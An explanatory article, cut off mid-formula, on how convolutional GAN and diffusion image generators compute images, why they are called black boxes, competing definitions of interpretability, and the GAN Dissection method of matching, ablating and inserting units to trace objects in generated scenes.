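# Interpretability of convolutional image generators and responsibility for the images they make

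## How a convolutional network produces an image

A convolutional image generator is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic, that turns random numbers into a picture. The constants in that arithmetic are called weights. The network's main operation is the convolution, in which a small set of weights slides over a grid of numbers. The weights start out random, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output resembles a large collection of example images.

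Generators of this kind became practical around 2015 and reached the general public in 2022, when programs such as Stable Diffusion began generating images from users' text descriptions. Artists have since complained that these programs imitate their work, litigants have contested the copyright status of the training data, and critics have pointed to stereotypes in the output. *How to Read a Generative AI Image System* (Salvaggio, 2023) collects examples of each. No person chose the weights, which complicates these complaints. It is therefore unclear how far anyone can explain why a particular picture came out as it did, and whether the lack of an explanation changes who is responsible for the picture.

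### Filters, feature maps and upsampling

To a computer, a colour image is a grid with three numbers at each pixel, for red, green and blue. A 512×512 image holds 786,432 of them. A convolution with a 3×3 filter computes one output value for each position (i, j):

$$y_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{c,u,v}\; x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

Here x is the input, c runs over its channels (the three colours, in the first layer), w holds the filter's weights and b is a constant. A filter over a colour image has 27 weights and one constant, and it uses the same 28 numbers at every position. A layer that connected every input number to every output number would need about 50 million weights to turn a 64×64 colour image into a single 64×64 grid.

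Suppose the image is greyscale and the filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Where the brightness is uniform, the terms cancel and the output is 0. Where the image goes from dark to light, left to right, the output is large and positive. The outputs form a new grid, called a feature map, that marks this kind of vertical edge. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own feature map, and the next layer's filters run over the whole stack of maps just as the first layer's ran over the three colours. Researchers call each feature map, or channel, a unit.

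A non-linear function follows each convolution. The usual one is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(y) = max(0, y). In the edge example, a change from light to dark gives a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero, so the map records only dark-to-light edges. Without a non-linear function, adding more layers would be no use, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, and a hundred convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one large convolution. ReLU breaks that equivalence, but as a result no simple formula links input to output.

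The receptive field of an output pixel is the region of the input that can affect it. One 3×3 convolution gives a 3×3 field, two give 5×5, and n give 2n+1 pixels on each side, so a stack would need about 256 layers before one pixel could depend on the full width of a 512-pixel image. Networks avoid needing so many layers by working at several resolutions. On a grid eight times smaller than the image in width and height, a single 3×3 filter spans 24 image pixels on each side.

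The network returns to full size by upsampling. In one common form, the "fractionally-strided" convolution, the layer spreads out the values of a small grid, puts zeros in the gaps, and then runs a filter over the result, which fills the gaps with weighted sums of their neighbours. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a grid that expands to 5×5 before the filter passes over it. Training sets the filter's weights, as it does the network's other weights, and so determines how the gaps are filled.

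### One pass: the GAN generator

The generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, consists of two networks. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Early GANs had layers in which every unit received the entire input, without information about which parts were next to each other. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) credits the move to convolutions in 2015 with making the method far more effective.

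*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) describes a generator that turns 100 random numbers into an image. A matrix multiplication first converts the numbers into a 4×4 grid with many feature maps. Four upsampling convolutions then each double the grid's width and height, which brings it to 64×64 pixels. ReLU follows every layer except the last, which uses Tanh to squeeze values into the range −1 to 1. The last layer has three feature maps, for the red, green and blue of the image. Once trained, the generator doesn't need the discriminator to produce images.

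Radford and colleagues trained one such generator on a little over 3 million photographs of bedrooms. Nobody assigned a meaning such as "window" or "bed" to any of the 100 input numbers. Yet when the researchers moved gradually from one random input to another, the rooms changed gradually too, and in one sequence a giant window slowly appeared in a room that had none. Training had given the input space some order that nobody designed, but this result does not establish whether people can identify that order by examining the network's units.

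### Many passes: the diffusion model

A diffusion model makes its image by removing noise in small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version from which most later systems descend. Training begins by spoiling good pictures. For a training image x₀ and a step t between 1 and 1,000, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

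where ε is a grid of independent draws from a bell curve and ᾱ is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. With the schedule Ho and colleagues chose, the weight on the picture is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000. By then almost nothing remains of the original, which is why generation can start from pure noise.

The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this prediction and the noise actually added. The network usually cannot predict the noise exactly, because many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one, so its best guess is an average over all of them. Subtracting the predicted noise moves the image towards pictures that are more probable given the training data, a direction theorists call the score.

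To generate, the program runs the network in a loop:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here ε_θ is the noise the network predicts, and α_t is ᾱ_t divided by ᾱ_{t−1}. Each round subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise z. The network uses the same weights in every round. The layout and large shapes form in the early rounds, and the fine detail forms later.

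The denoising network in this design is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, so that filters come to cover large parts of the picture, and its second half enlarges it again. Direct links carry feature maps from each stage of the first half to the stage of matching size in the second, which preserves detail that shrinking would lose. The plain U-Net is entirely convolutional, but the one Ho and colleagues built also had attention layers at its 16×16 stage, which let each position draw on every other position at once. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this mixture of convolution and attention as the mainstream.

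Early samplers needed all 1,000 denoising rounds. Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x typically take around 50, and SDXL-Turbo, a distilled model, takes one to four, according to *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

### Seed, prompt and decoder

The random numbers come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same integer, called the seed. In a GAN, the seed fixes the 100 inputs. In the sampler of Ho and colleagues, it fixes the starting noise and the 999 later additions of fresh noise. Deterministic samplers add no later noise, so only the starting noise varies. Anyone who has the weights, prompt, settings and seed can therefore make the same picture again, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so chance is not what makes these images hard to explain.

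A text prompt enters by way of a second network, the text encoder, which converts each word or fragment of a word into a vector, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes these vectors in through cross-attention layers. At every position p of its grid the layer computes a query vector q, and for every word n it computes a key k and a value v, each by multiplying with a trained matrix. It then works out

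$$a_{p,n} = \frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_p\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{out}_p = \sum_n a_{p,n}\,v_n$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights a at one position sum to 1 and set how much each word contributes there. The layer adds the result to the features at that position, and the convolutions that follow spread it to the neighbours. Most systems also run the denoiser twice per round, with and without the prompt, and push the image further along the difference between the two answers. A stronger push gives closer obedience to the prompt and less variety.

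Stable Diffusion does this on compressed codes instead of pixels. It uses an autoencoder, trained beforehand, with an encoder that compresses an image into a small code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. The widely used 2022 version of Stable Diffusion stores a 256×256 picture as a 32×32 grid with 4 channels, which takes 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that this allows a random code to decode into something sensible. When a user asks for a picture, the U-Net denoises a random code and the decoder turns the result into pixels, without using the encoder.

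The decoder never receives the prompt. Compression has thrown away some detail, so the decoder supplies fine texture from its training, and part of what a viewer sees at close range is this reconstruction. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe malformed lettering as one of the errors that a denoiser and its decoder can pass on. An account of the U-Net alone would leave out the decoder's contribution.

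### What is still convolutional in 2026

Transformers have mostly replaced convolutional U-Nets as the denoiser. Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and XL use U-Nets, while version 3 uses a transformer (*Redirecting the Flow*, 2026). A transformer cuts the image or its code into patches and relates them through attention layers. It is attractive because quality improves predictably with more computation, which U-Nets did not match. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) compares ten technical reports released between April 2025 and April 2026 and finds the U-Net "effectively retired at the frontier". A few of the ten systems produce images as a sequence of tokens, as a language model produces text.

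Many of the newer models also handle text differently, processing word tokens and image tokens together in the same attention layers, with no separate module for the prompt. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) argues that the U-Net was easier to edit and to fit with safeguards because cross-attention handled meaning and convolution handled spatial detail. If so, some of the best-understood generators are already a generation old, and the research supports this. Xiahou and colleagues experimented on SDXL-Turbo and two other Stable Diffusion models with U-Nets. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, did most of their work on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with one transformer as a check.

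Convolution has lasted better in the decoder, though no single design has prevailed. *RoAR-VAE* (October 2026) still starts from what it describes as the standard convolutional autoencoder, with about 84 million weights. *SpeeDiff* (2026) instead uses an autoencoder made of transformer blocks, and at least one of the ten frontier systems has dropped the convolutional autoencoder.

Some researchers want to remove the decoder and have the transformer output pixels directly, but a little convolution helps even in these models. Jiang and colleagues compared several final stages for such a model. A plain linear stage left visible grid lines where patches met. A small convolutional U-Net, with about 10 million weights against the main network's 6 billion, gave smoother joins with a fraction of the computation of a transformer-based stage. They suggest that convolution helps by letting neighbouring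 patches interact before the pixels are final, which is plausible, but they did not isolate this effect.

A full return to convolution is conceivable. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) replaced attention with a convolutional layer that improved a standard measure of image quality from 8.01 to 7.15 (lower is better) and ran 18% faster. The test used a research benchmark of small images sorted by category, which is very different from a commercial text-to-image product. Outsiders know little about the commercial products. Almost nothing has been published about how Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 work, so any statement about "current systems" is really about the open ones.

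### Three questions about one image

When a generated image upsets someone, one can ask which units, layers and denoising steps produced the offending part, and whether the network drew on a particular training photograph or a pattern spread over thousands. One can also ask who is responsible for the image, which can include the people who gathered the data, the company that trained the model, the operator of the website and the user who typed the prompt. The user's share is hard to settle because the prompt that reaches the network may not be the one the user typed. Salvaggio describes how DALL-E 3 alters requests, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* reports that leading systems routinely use a language model to expand short prompts into long ones.

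Interpretability is how well a person can tell from a network's internal workings why it gave a particular output. Responsibility for something means being properly open to praise or blame for it. Accountability is the obligation to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on a firm without finding anyone to blame.

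## Why these networks are called black boxes

Anyone can download and read the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the code that applies them. Yet researchers and journalists routinely call such networks black boxes, an engineering term for a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. A network with just three inputs can partly show how something can be open to inspection at every point and still be opaque.

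### A rule that changes with the input

A filter with weights (1, 1) that slides along a row of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, outputs a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₂ + x₃. If the next layer computes a − b, the x₂ cancels, so the two layers together compute x₁ − x₃ for every input.

With a ReLU between the layers, the input (3, 1, 2) gives a = 4 and b = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is 1, which is still x₁ − x₃. The input (3, 1, −2) gives a = 4 and b = −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 4, which is x₁ + x₂, whereas x₁ − x₃ would be 5. The weights are the same, but x₃ no longer affects the output and x₂ no longer cancels.

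| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | x₁ − x₃ |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ |
| negative | positive | −x₂ − x₃ |
| negative | negative | 0 |

Each ReLU works as a switch, so two of them give four rules, one for each combination of on and off. The effect of x₃ on the output depends on which rule applies. Under two of the rules, raising x₃ by 1 lowers the output by 1, and under the other two it does nothing. An image generator has far more switches. One layer with a 64×64 grid and 512 feature maps has 2,097,152.

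### Linear regions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. An activation pattern is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern, and the table above has four. Inside a region, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A network with n ReLUs can have at most 2ⁿ regions, so the limit for the layer of two million ReLUs is a number with more than 631,000 digits.

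Real networks have far fewer activation patterns than the theoretical maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the average number of patterns in a newly initialised network is at most the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs, however deep the network is. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this bound during training, even when the task was to memorise data. For a generator with 100 inputs and two million ReLUs, the bound has about 630 digits instead of 631,000, but that is still too many rules for anyone to list.

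A straight line between two inputs crosses far fewer linear regions than the whole input space contains. The number it crosses grows only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, a result from Hanin and Rolnick that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) cites. When Radford and colleagues moved gradually from one input to another and a window slowly appeared in the generated bedrooms, the generator was passing through a succession of formulas, one for each region.

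For any single input, however, anyone with the weights can find the exact formula by running the network, noting which switches are on, dropping the rest, and multiplying the remaining weights together. In the generator of Radford and colleagues, up to the final squeezing function, this gives 12,288 outputs (64×64 pixels in three colours), each a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus a constant. The formula has about 1.2 million weights, but it explains a window in the image only as weighted sums of random numbers that have no assigned meaning. A sufficiently different input would give different weights.

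Local formulas are more informative in denoisers, because there the inputs are pixels. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) removed every additive constant from a convolutional denoiser, so that its output is exactly

$$f(y) = A_y\,y$$

where y is the noisy image and A_y is a matrix that depends on y. Each row of A_y shows how strongly every noisy pixel contributed to one cleaned pixel. The denoiser therefore computes weighted averages, as an old-fashioned blurring filter does, but with weights that change to suit the picture. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) analysed the same kind of matrix to find which small changes to the noisy image leave the output alone.

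The technique also works in generators. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) describes ReLU U-Nets with 7.6 million weights and no additive constants, which produce good images when used for sampling. Geophysicists clean up seismic recordings with a U-Net, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence driven mask design for self-supervised seismic denoising* (2023) used the matrix to find the input pixels that most influence each output, so that a later denoiser could ignore them. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds a denoiser without additive constants from modern convolutional blocks, and nearly all of its competitors are 15 to 39 times larger or need the noise level as an extra input.

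Even so, the matrix applies only to one input and its output, as the seismic study points out. For a 512×512 colour image, it would have more than 618 billion entries. It can show which noisy pixels went into an eyebrow, but not why training produced weights that turn those pixels into an eyebrow.

### Smooth functions and normalisation

Most diffusion U-Nets don't have an exact local formula of this kind. The U-Nets of Ho and colleagues and of Stable Diffusion use a smooth curve called SiLU, y/(1 + e^−y), where the small example uses ReLU. With SiLU, the input (3, 1, 2) gives about 1.07 instead of 1, and (3, 1, −2) gives about 4.20 instead of 4, so the four rules no longer give the exact output. Because the slope of SiLU changes continuously, a weighted sum can only approximate the network near a given input.

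These U-Nets also use group normalisation, which takes a set of feature maps, subtracts their average over all positions and divides by their spread. A bright patch in one corner therefore slightly alters the values in the opposite corner, so a 3×3 filter's output, once normalised, depends on more than its neighbourhood. Attention layers link distant positions more directly. Each denoising round starts from the result of the previous one, so a full account of one picture would have to follow the effect of an early change through every later round.

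### Units with several meanings

Another way to explain the network, without formulas, is to give each unit a name, such as "window" or "grass". Researchers have matched some units of image generators to objects in this way, but other units respond to several things with no obvious connection. Training rewards the network for good images and does not favour units with a single meaning.

Mixed units are also to be expected because a network can store more concepts than it has units. Suppose two units have to record three concepts. Let "window" be the pair (1, 0), "grass" the pair (−0.5, 0.87) and "wheel" the pair (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120° apart. To measure how much of a concept is present, a later filter multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two products. If only a window is present, the three measurements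 are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU removes the negative values, which leaves the window alone. If a window and grass are both present, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU correctly removes the wheel, but the window and grass come out at half strength.

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It causes little interference when the concepts seldom appear together, and a layer with hundreds of units can hold very many arrows that are almost at right angles. It also depends on the non-linearity, since without ReLU the two stray values of −0.5 would stay in the result. A person who watched only the left-hand unit would see it rise for windows and fall for grass and wheels, and could make no sense of it. Researchers have trained tiny networks that learn patterns like this one. How far large image generators do the same is uncertain, partly because nobody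 has a complete list of the concepts in a picture to compare with the number of units.

### No single decision to explain

Most early work on explanation concerned classifiers, networks that assign a label to an input. A classifier's output is one choice, so a person can ask why it chose "dog" instead of "cat", but even this question is hard to answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one marking the pixels that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other those that counted as evidence for a flute. The two maps look essentially the same. They show where the evidence was in the photograph, but not how the network used it.

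A generator outputs hundreds of thousands of numbers but no alternative to compare them with. To ask "Why does the hand have six fingers?", a person has to pick out the hand, decide that the fingers need explaining, and choose what to compare them with. Two people who ask about the same picture may need different explanations, and an account of every pixel would not answer either person's question.

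### Opacity is not randomness

Chance does not explain why these networks are opaque, because fixing the seed makes a picture repeatable but no easier to explain. *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023) writes the whole system as an ordinary mathematical function of two inputs, the starting noise and the prompt. The throw of a die, by contrast, is unpredictable even though people understand how a die works.

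Fixing the noise is one of the best ways to study these models. If one word of the prompt changes while the noise and settings stay the same, that change caused any difference in the picture, apart from small numerical discrepancies. *Generalization in diffusion models* used a similar control when it trained two models on separate sets of face photographs and started both from the same noise image. Users can't fix the noise on a website that picks a new, hidden seed for every request.

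### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

A network can be opaque for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), separates three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the mismatch between optimisation over huge numbers of variables and the way people reason.

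Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque, as with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin argues from its documentation that people could understand it if its developer published it. Disclosure would fully solve the problem with COMPAS, but it would only make an unpublished image generator such as GPT-Image-2 more like Stable Diffusion, which outsiders can study but still can't fully explain.

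Lack of expertise affects most users. For *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) watched eight artists and hobbyists try an image tool and then surveyed 159 more. One of the eight said of the interface, "I don't know what half of these things mean". Another wanted to know what a setting called "creativity strength" did. In a later study with 17 people, explanations without jargon helped participants understand how the tool interpreted their prompts, although many still preferred to experiment by themselves. The researchers describe the tools as black boxes, but textbooks explain much of what confused these users.

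The mismatch of scale remains even after the company has published everything and the reader has learned the subject. Creel sets aside the other two kinds of opacity to concentrate on this one because it troubles the people who build the systems. The sections on regions, normalisation and mixed units all concern this mismatch.

### What would count as understanding

People mean different things when they call a model interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers used the word without defining it and gave conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models. He identified three things that "transparent" could mean. He wrote mainly about models that predict labels, but these three meanings also apply to image generators.

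A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A single 3×3 convolution from 512 feature maps to 512 others, on a 64×64 grid, takes about 9.7 billion multiplications. Working nonstop at one per second, a person would need about 306 years to compute that layer once. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. A generator fails this test because its inputs are random numbers. Lipton's third test, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution. No such general guarantee exists for deep networks, although recent work on small convolutional diffusion models derives a formula for the images they should produce after training.

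Lipton also argues that linear models are not automatically easier to interpret than deep ones, and the local formula for the bedroom generator supports him. The formula is linear, but it has over a million weights on meaningless inputs, so it is neither simulatable nor decomposable. Non-linearity is therefore only part of the problem. A fully linear generator of the same size would still be tedious to read, but the same weights would apply to every image, so what we learned from one image would apply to the others.

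Creel divides the question differently, by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing the procedure it carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that procedure, and run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and data. A person can have one kind without another. For an open model, a person can record the seed, prompt, settings and software and keep every intermediate value, which gives a good deal of run transparency. The code that defines a U-Net is short and readable. Functional transparency is missing for only half the system, because engineers wrote the training procedure and know exactly what it does, but nobody can state the procedure that training produced.

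Creel argues that someone could trace every neuron in a small network and predict its output, and still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. A computer can easily do the same tracing for a diffusion model, but those questions would remain.

Creel's discussion of LIME, a tool that explains single predictions, suggests why exactness doesn't help much. When a medical system diagnoses flu, LIME fits a small linear model to the system's behaviour near that patient and reports something like "sneeze, headache, no fatigue". A doctor can use this answer even though the original system never makes the calculation behind it. The local formula of a ReLU network matches the network exactly, but a doctor or an artist could do nothing with it. Anyone who explains a generated image has to trade exactness against usefulness, and ought to state which one the explanation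 favours.

Partial transparency can still help researchers find mistakes. Google researchers altered images to find what a classifier associated with the word "dumbbell", and the resulting images included pieces of human arms. They inferred that the training photographs had rarely or never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. The researchers couldn't state the classifier's procedure, but they found a flaw in its training data that they could correct. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency.

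### Could someone build an interpretable generator?

Rudin thinks that for decisions with serious consequences, such as bail or medical diagnosis, people should use models that are understandable from the start instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be that model, she argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Understandable models are often no less accurate. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

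Rudin explains such cases by arguing that limited data usually permit many different models of about the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. This argument is plausible for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, but much weaker for images. Individual pixels have no meaning, and Rudin accepts that sparsity, her usual way to make a model readable, makes no sense for them. She also accepts that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability.

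She offers a design for image classifiers that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images. It identifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it actually computes its answer from these comparisons. A similar generator would assemble pictures from identifiable pieces of training images and keep a record of each piece. People could use that record to answer some questions about copying very well, but nobody has shown that such a generator could match a modern diffusion model across arbitrary prompts. A 3D graphics program already comes close to the ideal, since every object, lamp and camera has a name and a setting, but people have to build the scene.

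The proposal also depends on a way to compare quality. Researchers can compare two bail models by how often they are right, but a request for "a quiet harbour at dusk" has no correct answer. Most pictures are not high-stakes decisions, so even on Rudin's terms the case for giving up quality for interpretability is weak when the picture is for a birthday card. The case is stronger when a picture could pass for evidence or depicts a real person.

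Rudin's warning about after-the-fact explanations also applies to image generators. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of the recidivism tool COMPAS. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, if an image generator keeps drawing surgeons as men, the explanation that its U-Net associates surgery with men may fit the pictures and still be wrong about the cause. The cause could be the text encoder, or a language model that rewrote the prompt before the U-Net ran.

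### Whether the term misleads

Researchers can look at every number inside a generator with public weights, record its activations, switch units off and run it again from the same noise, so it is not literally a black box. The term is literally accurate only for a commercial system that outsiders reach through a website, because the company withholds access to its internals.

Defenders of the term can reply that it describes what people can understand in practice. Rudin's definition allows this use, since it counts a function as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Even with access to Stable Diffusion's weights, nobody can yet explain, in a form that a person could check, how it turns noise into a face.

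Calling these networks black boxes is defensible, but the term hides who could make them easier to understand. A company that uses it may mean that no one can explain its model, that outsiders are not allowed to try, or that nobody in the company has looked. The difference matters when someone has to answer for a harmful picture. A more accurate description would state to whom a generator is opaque, in what respect, and whether disclosure, teaching or further research would help.

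## Matching units of a generator to objects in its images

Radford and colleagues found some order in the random numbers that enter a generator. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for order in the feature maps between those numbers and the picture. They wanted to know whether a generator that draws trees has particular units for trees, and whether those units cause the trees or are merely active when trees appear. Several later studies reused their method. The generators in *GAN Dissection* are now dated. They were GANs that each made one kind of scene, such as churches or kitchens, and took no text prompt.

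### Comparing a feature map with the finished picture

The method grew out of network dissection, which some of the same researchers had introduced for classifiers in 2017. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a classifier trained to name 365 kinds of place. The training labels did not mark aeroplanes, yet one unit became active on them. A cut-off on that unit's activity separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different photo collection with 85.6% accuracy. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

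A "tree unit" in a generator is part of the calculation that may produce a tree. It can't be detecting the tree, as a unit in a classifier could, because the generator computes the unit's value before the picture exists.

The generators in *GAN Dissection* were Progressive GANs, a design from 2018 that was then among the best. In the versions that make 256×256 pictures, the fourth layer has 512 units, each on an 8×8 grid, so one value corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels. To test a unit, the researchers enlarge its map to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. A separate network, called a segmenter, labels the pixels of the finished picture by object. The agreement between the two areas is their intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the total area that either one covers:

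$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\bigl|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\,\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\bigl|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\,\bigr|}$$

Here r_u^↑ is the enlarged map of unit u, t is the threshold, and s_c(x) is the set of pixels in image x that the segmenter assigns to class c. The bars count pixels, ∧ means "both", ∨ means "either", and 𝔼_z averages over many random inputs. If the unit marks 6,000 pixels, tables cover 5,000, and the two areas share 2,800, their union is 8,200 pixels and the IoU is 0.34. The researchers choose the threshold for each unit-class pair on a separate set of images, so that the marked area is as informative as possible about where the object is.

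One unit in the third layer of a dining-room generator matched tables with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.34. The tables it marked varied in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and the only obvious thing they shared was being tables. The unit's coarse grid keeps its IoU down because it can't follow the edge of a table top. Even so, 0.34 is well above the 0.05 required for a match, which also required a pixel accuracy above 0.75. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator 65 of 512 matched sofas.

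In a generator of living-room images, the first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and the units from layer 10 onwards matched edges, colours and materials. Better generators also had more matching units. When Progressive GAN's discriminator was given statistics about whole batches of images, the pictures improved and the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit rose by more than 40%.

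### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever tables appear might be drawing the tables, or it might be drawing the floor underneath them. To find out, Bau and colleagues intervened. They split the generator at a chosen layer, so that the early part computes the feature maps r and the later part f turns them into a picture. Then they changed some of the maps by hand and ran the later part again:

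$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

In x_a the chosen units U are set to zero at chosen positions P, which is called ablation. In x_i they are set to k, their average values at places where the object occurs, which is called insertion. Everything else stays as it was. The average causal effect of the units on class c is the difference in how much of the object the segmenter finds:

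$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\bigl[s_c(x_i)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\bigl[s_c(x_a)\bigr]$$

The researchers take the difference between how much of the tested area an object covers with the units on and with them off, then divide it by how much the object normally covers, so that rare and common objects can be compared. If trees cover 30% of the tested positions with the units on, 5% with them off, and 20% normally, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 1.25.

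Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try. The researchers instead gave each unit a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly they intervene on it. They optimised all the coefficients together to maximise the causal effect, with a penalty that kept most of them low, and selected the 20 units with the highest coefficients.

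In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units removed most of the people from 1,000 random pictures. Other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and for windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that this difference comes from the training photographs, since a conference room nearly always has chairs but may or may not have curtains. Windows fit this idea, because they were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Another possible explanation is that this generator uses as many units for tables as the dining-room generator does, so that switching off 20 leaves others working. The test switched off 20 units for every class, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

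Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper dropped the optimisation and took the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Removing them from a generator of church images cut the tree area by 53.3% over 10,000 images and left the buildings intact. Walls and windows appeared where trees had been. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the generator computes parts of the scene that it does not show. The result is suggestive, but the images would look much the same if the later layers had filled the gap with whatever usually continues a wall.

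The same paper cautions against treating a unit as the sole source of an object. One unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. But the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them.

### Doors, and the sky

In *GAN Dissection*, the researchers tried to insert doors into generated images of churches by setting 20 door units to the same fixed values at a single position of the generator's 8×8 grid. On a building, this produced a door whose size, orientation and style suited the building. Positions where a window already stood worked especially well. On a tree or in the sky, the same change produced no door.

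The 20 units therefore cause doors only in the right surroundings. Each later convolution combines a position with its neighbours, so whether the door survives depends on what else is in the feature maps. To see where the insertion fails, the researchers measured how much it changed every later layer. The change was small at layer 4 and grew to a peak at layer 12. By layer 14, its effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

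A generator presumably behaves like this because photographs of churches don't have doors in the sky, so a discriminator would have learned to classify such a picture as fake. Bau and colleagues list which later units suppress the signal, and by what calculation, among the questions their method could not answer. The method matches units to objects one layer at a time, whereas the suppression happens between layers.

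This sensitivity to surroundings was useful even without an explanation. By 2020 the group had built a painting program in which a user picks "tree" or "dome" and brushes over the picture. The program switches the 20 corresponding units on or off under the brush, and the rest of the generator fits the new object into the scene.

### Units that spoil the picture

GANs of this period often left smears, holes or transparent patches, called artefacts, in their images. To trace them, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images and looked at the ten that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4, noting which units came with visible flaws. A person found 20 such units in about ten minutes, and the researchers then switched them off.

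They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for generated images. An existing image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of numbers. For a large set of real pictures and a large set of generated ones, the researchers compute the average list, μ, and the covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is

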